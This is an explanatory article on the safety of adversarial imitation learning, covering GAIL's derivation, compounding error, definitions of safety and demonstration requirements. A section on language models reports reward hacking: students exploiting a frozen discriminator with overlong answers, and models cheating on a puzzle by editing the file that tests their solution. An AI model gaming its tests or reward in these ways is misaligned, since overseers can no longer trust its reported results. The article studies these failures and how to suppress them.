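# Safety of adversarial imitation learning: data requirements and rare constraint violations

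## Learning from demonstrations and what counts as safe

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it, rather than from hand-written rules or a score. It suits tasks that are easier to show than to specify, such as driving or tying a knot. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists ALVINN among the first successes. This 1988 neural network had a single hidden layer of five units. It learned to turn camera images into driving actions and drove a vehicle across North America.

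Adversarial imitation learning (AIL) is a later family of such methods. It trains a classifier, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's, and adjusts the learner until the discriminator can no longer tell them apart. AIL can bring a learner close to the expert's average performance with few recordings, but this does not guarantee safety. A robot can match its teacher on average over a thousand runs and still do something in one of them that the teacher never did, because a single run barely changes the average.

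### The robot and its vocabulary

The example throughout is a small simulated robot that drives around a flat floor and must reach a goal without touching the hazards in between. It comes from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a set of test tasks for safe learning. In the version that *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, eight hazards lie at random positions, and the goal moves to a new position each time the robot reaches it.

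At every time step the robot is in some *state* $s$, which consists of its position, heading and speed, and the locations of the goal and hazards. It takes an *action* $a$, here a push forwards or backwards and a turn. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions. The number of steps $T$ is the *horizon*. The usual mathematical model, a Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

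Each step also carries two numbers. The *reward* $r$ measures progress on the task, and the *cost* $c$ measures harm, such as contact with a hazard. The *return* is the sum of rewards over a run. Many methods shrink later terms by a *discount* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so the two quantities of interest are

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

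Theorists usually evaluate an imitator by the *imitation gap*, which *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) defines as the expert's expected return minus the learner's. This definition does not include the second sum.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, recorded 40 runs of the robot task with humans controlling the robot by keyboard. The humans averaged a return of 11.39 and a cost of exactly zero. An adversarial imitator trained on those runs averaged a return of 7.17 and a cost of 44.8. A robot trained only on reward, with no demonstrations and no penalty for hazards, had a cost of 49.15. The imitator was therefore only slightly safer than the reward-trained robot, even though its demonstrations contained no violations. The imitator's cost is a rough estimate,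 averaged over three training runs with a standard deviation of 18.6, but even with that spread it is well above zero.

### Behavioural cloning and compounding error

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use the recordings. It uses supervised learning to fit a policy that maps each recorded state to the expert's action, which is treated as the correct answer. Training needs only the recordings, so the robot does not have to move.

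Supervised learning assumes that test inputs come from the same source as training inputs. This assumption fails once the clone moves the robot, because the policy's own actions determine which states come next. Suppose the clone turns slightly too late near a hazard. The robot is now closer to the hazard than the human ever drove it, none of the 40 recordings contains the right action for that position, and the next action is more likely to be wrong than the last one. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) calls the mismatch between the training states and the states the policy reaches *covariate shift*, and the drift that follows *compounding error*.

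In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) derived a worst-case bound on the cost of this drift. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the clone's action differs from the expert's in states drawn from the expert's runs, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Before the first such mistake, the clone and expert pass through the same states and incur the same cost. After it, nothing in the training data constrains the clone, and in the worst case it incurs the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. The probability of a mistake by step $t$ is at most about $t\epsilon$, so summing over a run of $T$ steps gives an extra cost of roughly $T^2\epsilon/2$, or up to $T^2\epsilon$ if the mistakes cluster at the start.

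In a run of 100 steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a slip at each step, the robot would average 0.1 slips if slips were isolated. If the first slip spoils everything after it, the expected number of bad steps is about five. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that the bound is tight, meaning that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the horizon. The bound also holds for any cost between 0 and 1, so it covers contact with hazards as well as lost time.

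In their remedy, DAgger (dataset aggregation), the learner drives, the expert labels the states the learner reached with the action the expert would have taken there, and the learner retrains on all the data collected so far. The extra cost then falls to about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now measured on the learner's own states and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. $u$ is small on open floor but large wherever a single wrong turn makes a crash unavoidable.

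DAgger reduces the drift but does not make the resulting policy safe. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, used DAgger to train simulated racing cars to imitate an expert whose actions passed through a safety filter. The filtered expert committed no violations and lapped in 5.219 seconds. The imitators lapped slightly faster, in 5.189 seconds, but broke a constraint in 24 of 360 runs.

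Later studies differ on how strongly the gap depends on the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic growth is partly due to the training loss. If cloning maximises the log-probability of the expert's actions, the expert is deterministic, and the policy class contains the expert and shares its parameters across time steps, then the gap grows only linearly with the horizon. It does not grow at all if the total reward also stays within a fixed range. Their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game are consistent with this. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports strong horizon dependence for cloning in partially observable tasks, and suggests that it comes more from a policy class that cannot represent the expert than from a shortage of data. That explanation reconciles the two results fairly well, but horizon dependence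 remains a concern when a robot copies a human at a keyboard, because the human may well act on information that the robot's state does not record.

Imitation is harder when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that error can then grow exponentially with the horizon if the imitator is a smooth, deterministic policy, even when the expert is also smooth and deterministic and the physical system damps out disturbances by itself. The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, that the learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations. Any smooth policy it learns will imitate badly or destabilise one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, applying no control eventually worked better than every learned policy. The paper deliberately constructed this worst case and also identified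 ways to avoid it, such as using demonstrations that cover enough of the state space. Predicting several actions at a time also helps. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) attributes that benefit to predicting the expert's actions from earlier states, since a policy that merely acts on delayed information gets the same reduction in compounding error.

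### Inverse reinforcement learning and the two data budgets

Inverse reinforcement learning uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function under which the expert's behaviour scores well, then trains a policy on that reward by trial and error. If the inferred reward favours approaching the goal and avoiding hazards, it can guide a robot even in positions that no human visited. The inferred reward is still a guess, because many rewards fit the same demonstrations. GAIL, the 2016 algorithm that most later AIL methods build on, also trains by trial and error but uses the discriminator's output in place of an inferred reward.

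Trial and error is what matters for compounding error, because it lets the learner find out where its own mistakes lead. The exponential lower bound of Simchowitz and colleagues applies to inverse reinforcement learning as much as to cloning if the learner has no further contact with the environment.

AIL needs both expert demonstrations and practice in the environment, so its data requirements have two measures. *Expert sample complexity* is the number of demonstrations needed to reach a given imitation gap, and *interaction complexity* is the amount of practice needed to reach it. Cloning needs only demonstrations, while DAgger needs both and also requires the expert to be available during practice.

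"Sample efficient" can mean needing few expert demonstrations or little environment interaction, and papers do not always specify which. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) called GAIL quite sample efficient in expert data but not particularly so in environment interaction. It needed about as much interaction as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had needed to train the expert from rewards. *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) used the phrase for a method that reduces interaction, and stated that it did not mean fewer demonstrations. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) lists separate lower bounds for demonstrations and interaction, so having more of one does not necessarily make up for too little of the other.

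### Four senses of safe

"Safe" is at least as slippery. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven ways of writing a safety constraint, and that leaves out several. Four senses are enough here:

- **Low average cost.** The expected total cost of a run stays below a limit.
- **Low cost in the worst runs.** The average cost over, say, the worst tenth of runs stays below a limit. This average goes by the name conditional value at risk (CVaR).
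- **Few expected violations.** The expected number of unsafe steps stays within a budget, however mild or severe each one is.
- **No violation at all.** The constraint holds on every run that the stated assumptions permit.

Suppose the robot's cost at each step is the force of contact, from 0 for no contact to 1 for a full-speed hit, with no discounting. The limits are 0.1 for average cost, 0.5 for cost in the worst tenth of runs, and 0.05 for the expected number of steps in contact per run. The results for four hypothetical policies are as follows.

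| Policy | Average cost | Average cost, worst tenth | Expected steps in contact | Can it touch a hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ploughing: in 1 run of 100, eight steps of full-force contact | 0.08 | 0.8 (fails) | 0.08 (fails) | Yes (fails) |
| Brushing: in every run, one touch of force 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 (fails) | Yes (fails) |
| Bumping: in 1 run of 100, one full-force hit | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 | Yes (fails) |
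| Fenced: stays out of reach of every hazard | 0 | 0 | 0 | No, if the assumptions hold |

The ploughing policy passes on its average because 99 clean runs dilute the bad one, but looking at only the worst tenth of runs reveals the problem. The brushing policy has no bad tail because all its runs are alike, but it touches something in every run, which may be acceptable if the object is a foam bollard but not if it is a person. The bumping policy passes all three numerical tests but would still produce about 10,000 full-speed collisions in a million runs.

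The ranking depends on how the limits are set. Raising the contact budget from 0.05 to 0.1 lets the ploughing policy meet it, though the policy still fails on the worst tenth. Narrowing the tail from the worst tenth to the worst hundredth raises the bumping policy's figure from 0.1 to 1. The discount also matters. At $\gamma=0.99$, a collision at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007 in the sum, so harm late in a run can have almost no effect on a discounted average.

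An expected-violation budget also limits the *violation rate*, the share of runs with at least one violation. The chance of any violation can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of 0.05 caps the violation rate at 5%. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to turn a limit on expected cost into a limit $\delta$ on the chance of an unsafe run. It adds 1 for each unsafe step, subtracts an equal share of $\delta$ at every step, and requires the expected total to be at most zero. With discounting, the guarantee is slightly looser. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The ploughing policy touches a hazard in only 1% of runs but still exceeds a budget of 0.05, because each of those runs contains eight unsafe steps, which gives an expected 0.08 per run.

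A toy problem in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) shows how different an expected budget is from a hard limit. One action earns a unit of reward and does a unit of damage, and the other stops the damage. Under a hard limit of five units, the best policy takes the damaging action exactly five times in every run. Under an expected budget of five, the paper's optimal policy takes it with probability 5/6 at each step. Damage then averages exactly five units, but one run in six ends with none and about 13% end with more than ten.

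*Saute RL* (2022) describes safety with probability one as much stronger than limits on the average or on CVaR. A worst-case guarantee is slightly stronger still, because it covers every run within its assumptions, including runs with probability zero under a model. The guarantee depends entirely on those assumptions. If the fenced policy's proof assumes that hazards stay still, it no longer applies once someone moves one.

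### Violations in training and after deployment

Each of the four senses of safety can be applied to training runs or to deployed runs, and the results can differ. A behavioural clone does not act while it learns, so it can violate constraints only after deployment. An AIL learner has to act while it learns, and it performs poorly at first. In Cao and Borrelli's racing experiments, nearly every test run before epoch 90 of 300 ended in a violation, under every training method they tried. Their best method had no violations in the periodic tests after epoch 230, but it had 7 in 720 runs in the larger final evaluation.

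In a simulator, those early crashes waste only computing time. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training to move into the real world as simulators fail to capture its complexity. A robot that injures someone there while exploring has failed, however good its final policy is. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) therefore requires constraints to hold with probability one during training as well.

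Safe training does not guarantee safe deployment either. A filter can protect a robot during training by replacing dangerous actions before they reach the motors, but Cao and Borrelli note that the safety guarantee then applies only to the filtered actions. The underlying policy may have learned to drive straight at hazards because the filter always corrected it, and it could do so if deployed without the filter.

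## How a policy and a discriminator are trained against each other

GAIL alternates between updating its discriminator and updating its policy. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are trained the same way, with an image generator in place of the policy. Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* derives the method from inverse reinforcement learning rather than from GANs, and the derivation shows what a GAIL policy copies from its expert.

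### From learning a cost to matching visits

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a cost function under which the expert does better than every other policy. Write $\ell(s,a)$ for this learned cost. It is separate from the safety cost $c$, and nothing in the training data marks which states are hazardous. The version that Ho and Ermon used solves

$$\max_{\ell}\;\Big(\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell(s,a)]-H(\pi)\Big)-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ell(s,a)],$$

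where $\pi_E$ is the expert, each expectation is a discounted sum over a run, and the entropy $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy's actions are. For any candidate cost, the inner minimisation finds the expert's strongest competitor. The outer maximisation picks the cost under which the expert beats that competitor by the widest margin. The entropy term breaks ties in favour of the more random policy.

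Solving this directly is slow because each candidate cost function requires a full round of reinforcement learning to find the strongest competing policy. The solution is also only a cost function, so getting a policy from it takes one more round.

The way around this is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a)=\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr\nolimits_\pi\big[s_t=s\text{ and }a_t=a\big].$$

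The expected cost of a policy is $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\ell(s,a)$, so two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same discounted average of every cost or reward. The occupancy measure also determines the policy, through $\pi(a\mid s)=\rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. If the robot's occupancy in some state is 3 for turning left and 1 for going straight, it turns left there 75% of the time.

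This makes the correspondence between policies and occupancy measures one-to-one, except in states that the policy never reaches, where the formula divides zero by zero. Matching the expert's occupancy measure perfectly therefore does not determine what the robot would do if something pushed it into a state the expert never reaches.

Not every table of non-negative numbers is a valid occupancy measure. The visits to a state have to equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals from other states. These conditions are linear, so the valid occupancy measures form a convex set, and that allows the minimisation and maximisation above to change places. Ho and Ermon added a penalty $\psi(\ell)$ on cost functions, the regulariser, and proved that learning a cost and then optimising a policy for it gives the same policy as solving

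$$\min_{\pi}\;-H(\pi)+\psi^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E}),\qquad \psi^*(x)=\sup_{\ell}\;\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,\ell(s,a)-\psi(\ell).$$

Here $\psi^*$ is the maximum, over all cost functions, of the total cost assigned to the difference in visits minus the penalty on the cost function. Without a penalty, a cost function can make this total arbitrarily large if the visits differ for any state-action pair, so $\psi^*$ is finite only when the policy matches the expert exactly. The learned cost in effect enforces this match, so an algorithm that aims for the match directly does not need to learn the cost first. The proof covers finite sets of states and actions, but the experiments used neural networks on continuous ones, so the theorem motivates the algorithm more than it guarantees the algorithm's results.

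### The regulariser that makes it a classification game

Between no penalty at all and a rigid restriction on the cost there is a lot of room. Ho and Ermon allowed any cost that is negative everywhere, and set the penalty to

$$\psi_{GA}(\ell)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[-\ell(s,a)-\log(1-e^{\ell(s,a)})\big].$$

The penalty rises steeply if the expert's own pairs get a cost close to zero, the highest value available. This looks arbitrary until one substitutes $\ell=\log D$, with $D$ between 0 and 1. The $-\ell$ in the penalty then cancels the expert's half of the difference in visits, which leaves

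$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_\pi-\rho_{\pi_E})=\max_{D}\;\sum_{s,a}\Big(\rho_\pi(s,a)\log D(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big)\Big).$$

The discriminator is trained with the standard objective for a classifier that estimates the probability $D$ that a pair came from the learner. It therefore acts as a cost function for the policy.

For a single pair, the expression to maximise is $\rho_\pi\log D+\rho_{\pi_E}\log(1-D)$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the ideal discriminator

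$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)+\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}.$$

Substituting $D^*$ into the objective, with both occupancy measures rescaled to sum to one, gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence minus $\log 4$. This divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two and adds the results. It is zero if the distributions agree and $\log 4\approx1.39$ if they do not overlap (many textbooks define it as half this value). GAIL therefore minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, minus an entropy bonus $\lambda H(\pi)$. In the original experiments, $\lambda$ was zero on every task except reaching with a simulated arm.

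Suppose that the robot's behaviour comes in only three kinds, with these shares of its time:

| Behaviour | Expert's share | Learner's share | Ideal $D$ | Cost $\log D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting close past a hazard | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | −0.29 |
| Driving on open floor | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Swinging wide of a hazard | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The divergence here is about 0.105. The learner is trained to minimise cost, and each step it shifts from cutting close to swinging wide lowers its cost by 1.10. Cutting close has a high cost only because the learner does it three times as often as the expert. If the expert did it three times as often as the learner, it would have the lowest cost in the table. Once the learner's shares match the expert's, $D$ is 0.5 and the cost is −0.69 everywhere, so changing the policy no longer lowers the cost.

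### One training round

In practice nobody knows the two occupancy measures, so GAIL estimates everything from samples. Each round goes as follows.

1. The current policy drives for a batch of runs, which supplies fresh state-action pairs from the learner. The demonstrations stay the same throughout.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step that raises the average of $\log D$ on the learner's pairs and of $\log(1-D)$ on the expert's. It takes only this one step and does not train to convergence.
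3. For each action in the batch, the algorithm adds up the discounted values of $\log D$ from that step to the end of the run.
4. The policy takes a step that makes actions with low totals more likely. GAIL uses trust region policy optimisation here, a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move in one update.

The running total in step 3, which behavioural cloning lacks, addresses compounding error because the penalty for a late turn includes the high values of $D$ in all the unfamiliar positions that follow.

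The discriminator has to keep learning because its costs are valid only near the policy that produced them. If it were frozen at the values in the table, the lowest-cost policy would swing wide all the time, at −1.39 a step, although the expert does so only 30% of the time. If the discriminator were then retrained on this policy, its ideal value for swinging wide would rise to $1/1.3\approx0.77$ and the cost to −0.26, turning the lowest-cost behaviour into the highest-cost one. Small policy steps and regular discriminator updates are meant to prevent this oscillation.

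Another problem is that the derivation assumes runs never end, while many real tasks stop at success. Because $\log D$ is always negative, every extra step lowers the total cost. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that matches its expert perfectly and finishes in 20 steps has a total cost of about −12.6, while one that could continue indefinitely at −0.69 a step would reach about −69. Training can therefore favor hovering next to the goal over reaching it. Discriminator-Actor-Critic, a later algorithm, corrects this by also learning a value for what comes after the end of a run.

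### Choosing a different divergence

The Jensen-Shannon divergence follows from one choice of regulariser, and other choices give other algorithms. Many of them fit the template

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{\ell\in\mathcal{C}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\ell(s,a)],$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of cost functions that the opponent may use. A difference between learner and expert counts only if some function in $\mathcal{C}$ can detect it, so choosing $\mathcal{C}$ is a design decision with consequences for safety.

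The oldest version restricts $\mathcal{C}$ to weighted sums of hand-picked features, such as speed or distance to the goal, with weights of limited size. The worst case is then the Euclidean distance between the learner's average features and the expert's. This distance takes little compute, but if distance to the nearest hazard is not one of the features, a robot can match the expert on every feature and still drive through hazards. Ho and Ermon found that such methods did worse than random actions on a simulated four-legged walker.

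If $\mathcal{C}$ contains every cost function with values between 0 and 1, the worst case is the total variation distance, again with the occupancy measures rescaled to sum to one. The opponent assigns a cost of 1 wherever the learner goes more often than the expert and 0 elsewhere, which gives 0.2 in the three-behaviour example. Theorists like this distance because it directly limits the imitation gap, which can't exceed the distance divided by $1-\gamma$ when rewards are between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a distance of 0.2 therefore allows the learner to fall short by up to 20 out of a possible 100. The distance is a crude training signal because a pair that the learner visits 1% too often gets the same cost as one that it visits three times too often.

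The Wasserstein distance allows any cost function that changes no faster than a chosen distance between state-action pairs. Suppose an expert always passes a hazard at exactly 50 cm, one learner passes at 45 cm, and another passes at 5 cm. Neither learner overlaps with the expert, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 4$ for both and does not show which is closer. The Wasserstein distance is 5 cm for the first learner and 45 cm for the second. However, someone has to define the distance, including how many degrees of heading are equivalent to a centimetre, and a centimetre that makes the difference between clearance and contact counts the same as any other.

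AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) keeps the discriminator but rewards the policy with $\log(1-D)-\log D$, which is about −1.10, 0 and 1.10 for the three behaviours in the table. With an ideal discriminator, the average of this reward over the learner's visits is minus the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the learner to the expert. That divergence becomes infinite if the learner does anything the expert never does. AIRL also structures the discriminator so that part of it can serve as a reward function after training, including in an environment with different dynamics. GAIL produces no comparable reward function, because its ideal discriminator ends up at 0.5 everywhere.

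Some recordings, such as videos, show the expert's movements but not the actions that produced them. The discriminator can then compare pairs of successive states instead of states and actions, as in GAIfO (generative adversarial imitation from observation). The learner has to find actions that produce the same transitions, and the discriminator cannot distinguish two actions with the same visible effect, even if one of them strains the motor.

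In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) treat choosing a divergence as choosing which function of the discriminator's output to use as a reward. They multiply that reward by a test of whether an answer is correct, so it must never be negative, since otherwise a higher pass rate could lower the total. They also want it bounded, to keep the policy updates from becoming noisy. The simplest candidate is $1-D$, the probability that the output came from the demonstrator. With an ideal discriminator, its average corresponds to the Vincze-Le Cam divergence.

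That correspondence is not always exact. The discriminator is held fixed during each policy step, so the step follows the gradient of the stated divergence only if the discriminator's dependence on the policy contributes nothing to that gradient. This condition holds in GAIL, because the discriminator maximises the same expression that the policy minimises, but it fails with $1-D$. A perfect match is still a fixed point of the training, but the path to it, and where an imperfect learner gets stuck, can differ from what the stated divergence suggests.

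### What it means to recover the expert from finite data

With no regulariser, the theorem guarantees a policy whose occupancy measure equals the expert's. But only a sample from the expert's occupancy measure is available, and matching that sample exactly would be a mistake.

If each of the 40 recorded runs of the robot task lasts 1,000 steps, the recordings contain 40,000 steps. Dividing the floor into 100 by 100 squares and allowing 36 headings and ten speeds gives 3.6 million combinations, of which the recordings can cover at most 40,000, or about 1%. The recorded frequency of all the others is zero. Ho and Ermon point out that under exact matching the learner would have to avoid all of those, purely for lack of data. The robot could not do this, because the hazards are in new places in each run. Exact matching would also reproduce accidents of the sample, such as a detour that the human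 happened to take once.

A behavior's absence from the recordings is weak evidence that it is dangerous. The recordings contain no collisions, but they also omit many sensible detours and recoveries. A policy that matched the recordings exactly would do none of these. Relaxing the match allows the detours and recoveries, but it can also allow collisions, because the data have no labels to distinguish safe missing behaviors from dangerous ones.

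A discriminator with unlimited capacity would bring the problem back. It could memorise the recorded pairs and set $D$ to 0 on them and 1 everywhere else. With continuous positions, the learner would practically never hit a recorded pair exactly, so every step would have a cost of $\log 1=0$ and the policy would get no guidance. GAIL avoids this because its discriminator is limited. The original was a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Its output changes smoothly between nearby inputs, so $D$ is below 1 for pairs close to a recorded one.

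In practice, "recovering expert behaviour" therefore means only that a particular network, after a particular amount of training, could no longer separate the learner's visits from the recorded ones. This is weaker than its meaning in the theorem, and experiments usually check even less. When Ho and Ermon report exact expert performance on a simulated humanoid, they are comparing average task scores, not occupancy measures.

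### The same game with language models

Since 2025, several groups have used this game to train language models from example answers. The prompt serves as the state and the complete answer as the action. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) notes that the environment has no real dynamics in this setting, since each run is a single choice. It also interprets self-play fine-tuning, in which a model learns to prefer expert answers to its own earlier ones, as a form of adversarial imitation.

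One use is to copy a commercial model whose owner sells its answers but not its internal probabilities. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small open models (the students) on about 200,000 answers from GPT-5-Chat (the teacher). The discriminator receives a teacher answer and a student answer to the same prompt and learns to score the teacher's higher. The student then learns by reinforcement, with the discriminator's score of its answers as the reward. On the main test set, graded by another model, a student with 14 billion parameters improved from 50.0 to 52.1, compared with 50.6 after supervised training on the same answers and 51.7 for the teacher. *TAD* (2026) applies the idea to robots, training a student on a fixed set of a teacher's trajectories with a reward based on observed robot features.

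The other use is to teach reasoning where no program can check the answers. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) used a single model as both the policy and a critic that picks out the expert's answer from a pair or declares a tie. On an arithmetic puzzle, this method reached 54.4% accuracy, against 40.7% for supervised training and 57.7% for reinforcement learning with a real answer checker. It trailed reinforcement learning by more on harder mathematics, where their biggest model scored 57.5% with this method and 66.2% with the checker.

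Experiments confirm that a student can learn to exploit a frozen discriminator. When Ye and colleagues froze theirs, the student was exploiting it after about 300 steps with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, far from the teacher's style. When the discriminator kept updating, there was no sign of this over thousands of steps. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) shows why this happens, using a discriminator with only eight named features of an answer, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The discriminator had learned to rate longer answers as more expert-like. When it was frozen, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, against 532 in the demonstrations, and it ended up rating the model's answers as more expert-like than the expert's own. With regular refitting, the length stayed near 648 tokens. Both runs started from a model already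 trained on the demonstrations with supervised learning, and this starting model beat the original model in 79.0% of decided comparisons. Training against the frozen discriminator lowered that figure to 58.1%, while training with regular refitting raised it to 85.8%.

Refitting can cause problems if the discriminator forgets what it learned earlier. Cai and colleagues saw the policy cycle through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones once the discriminator no longer detected them. To prevent this, they now draw half of the discriminator's training examples from a store of all past answers. Removing that store cut accuracy from 41.3% to 35.4% on the mathematics task with their smallest model. On poetry, the rewards of the policy and discriminator still oscillated.

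A discriminator can also learn the wrong difference between expert and model texts. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that labelling every expert text as good and every model text as bad teaches the discriminator style more than sound reasoning. They instead count a model's reasoning as good if its final answer agrees with the expert's, and they add expert texts with deliberate errors to the bad examples. Their method beat supervised training in seven of nine settings when they chose the best reward variant for each. But it departs from strict imitation, because the discriminator no longer estimates who wrote the text. In some runs, the learned reward also rose without a lasting gain in accuracy, so a discriminator close to chance does not prove that the policy is good.

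None of these studies was designed to measure rare failures. They mainly report average accuracies, grades from judge models and win rates, which would hardly change if a model gave a disastrous answer once in 10,000 prompts. Damani and colleagues come closest to counting failures, using a puzzle in which the model can cheat by editing the file that tests its solution. After supervised training followed by reinforcement learning on the flawed test, models cheated more than 96% of the time. Adding the discriminator reduced this to 1%, or about eight cases in 800 test problems. A tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating, so a perfect imitator would have cheated 10% of the time, and matching the data can't fully explain the reduction. The result is good evidence that the discriminator can suppress a failure that would otherwise become common, but little evidence about whether it prevents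 failures that are already rare without it.

The reasoning of Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, comes closest to the problem. They observe that the discriminator stops training on a failure when it is missing from the student's latest answers, even though the student can still produce it. To address this, they keep a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons and draw half of each training batch from it. With this change, grades improved by one to two percentage points on average, and the discriminator fell below chance once in a training run instead of six times. They did not count how often any particular failure occurred before and after the change.

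The pool of older answers should help with failures that used to be common and have become rare, but it does much less for failures that were always rare. A failure with a probability of one in 10,000 appears in about one in 40 batches of 256 answers. Filling half of each batch with older answers doesn't raise the expected number of examples if older versions of the student failed just as rarely.

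## How many expert demonstrations are needed

An imitator may need anywhere from one demonstration to many millions, depending mostly on the consequences of a mistake and how consistently the expert acts.

The early evidence favoured AIL. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. The experts were neural networks trained by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward, and each demonstration supplied about 50 state-action pairs. The table shows average scores with the smallest and largest datasets on the six tasks that used the MuJoCo physics simulator. Random actions score 0 and the expert scores 100.

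| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4 / 25 | 1 / 95 | 101 / 100 |
| HalfCheetah | 4 / 25 | −4 / 84 | 101 / 108 |
| Walker | 4 / 25 | 0 / 24 | 73 / 102 |
| Ant | 4 / 25 | 39 / 77 | 76 / 98 |
| Humanoid | 80 / 240 | 13 / 59 | 107 / 108 |
| Reacher | 4 / 18 | 82 / 98 | 28 / 96 |

On tasks other than Reacher, in which a simulated arm moves to a target, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of expert performance at every dataset size. Cloning usually needed far more data to get close, and on the humanoid it never passed 60%. On Reacher, cloning did better. With four demonstrations it scored 82, while GAIL scored 28 with its entropy bonus and did worse than random actions without it.

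These numbers are noisy. Except on Reacher, each MuJoCo score comes from a single trained policy, and cloning on Walker scored 89 with 11 demonstrations but only 19 with 18. Performance can also vary widely between runs of the same policy. GAIL's Walker policy trained on four demonstrations averaged 4,878 points across 50 runs with a standard deviation of 2,848, probably because it did well in some runs and failed badly in others. The policy trained on 11 demonstrations had a higher mean, 6,850, and was more reliable, with a standard deviation of 39.

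### Why one demonstration can be enough

*Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, by Xu, Li and colleagues, extends the comparison down to a single demonstration. They measured the imitation gap for runs of different lengths on Hopper, a one-legged robot that must hop forwards without falling. Their AIL method minimises the total variation distance rather than the Jensen-Shannon divergence used in GAIL.

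| Steps per run | Gap for cloning | Gap for AIL |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 16 |
| 500 | 571 | −6 |
| 1,000 | 2,543 | 33 |
| 2,000 | 6,241 | −32 |

A negative gap means the learner scored slightly higher than its expert, although none of the AIL gaps differs clearly from zero. At 100 steps, the methods perform about equally. At 1,000 steps, cloning fails almost completely, and increasing the number of demonstrations from one to ten only reduces its gap to about 1,397.

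Xu and colleagues start their explanation with Hopper, a robot that falls over after a wrong action and earns nothing from then on. Their mathematical model has a finite number of states, some good and some bad. In a good state, the expert's action earns a reward of 1 and leads to another good state, chosen at random. Any other action earns 0 and leads to a bad state. Bad states give no reward, and there is no way back to a good state. The expert always acts correctly, and the learner knows the probability of every transition.

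Their smallest example has only two steps and can be adapted to the robot on the flat floor. Suppose the robot starts on the left or the right side with equal probability. On either side, the expert's action gives a reward of 1 and moves the robot to a random side. The other action gives no reward and drops the robot into a pit, where it stays. There are two demonstrations, and both start on the left. After the first step, the robot is on the left in one demonstration and on the right in the other.

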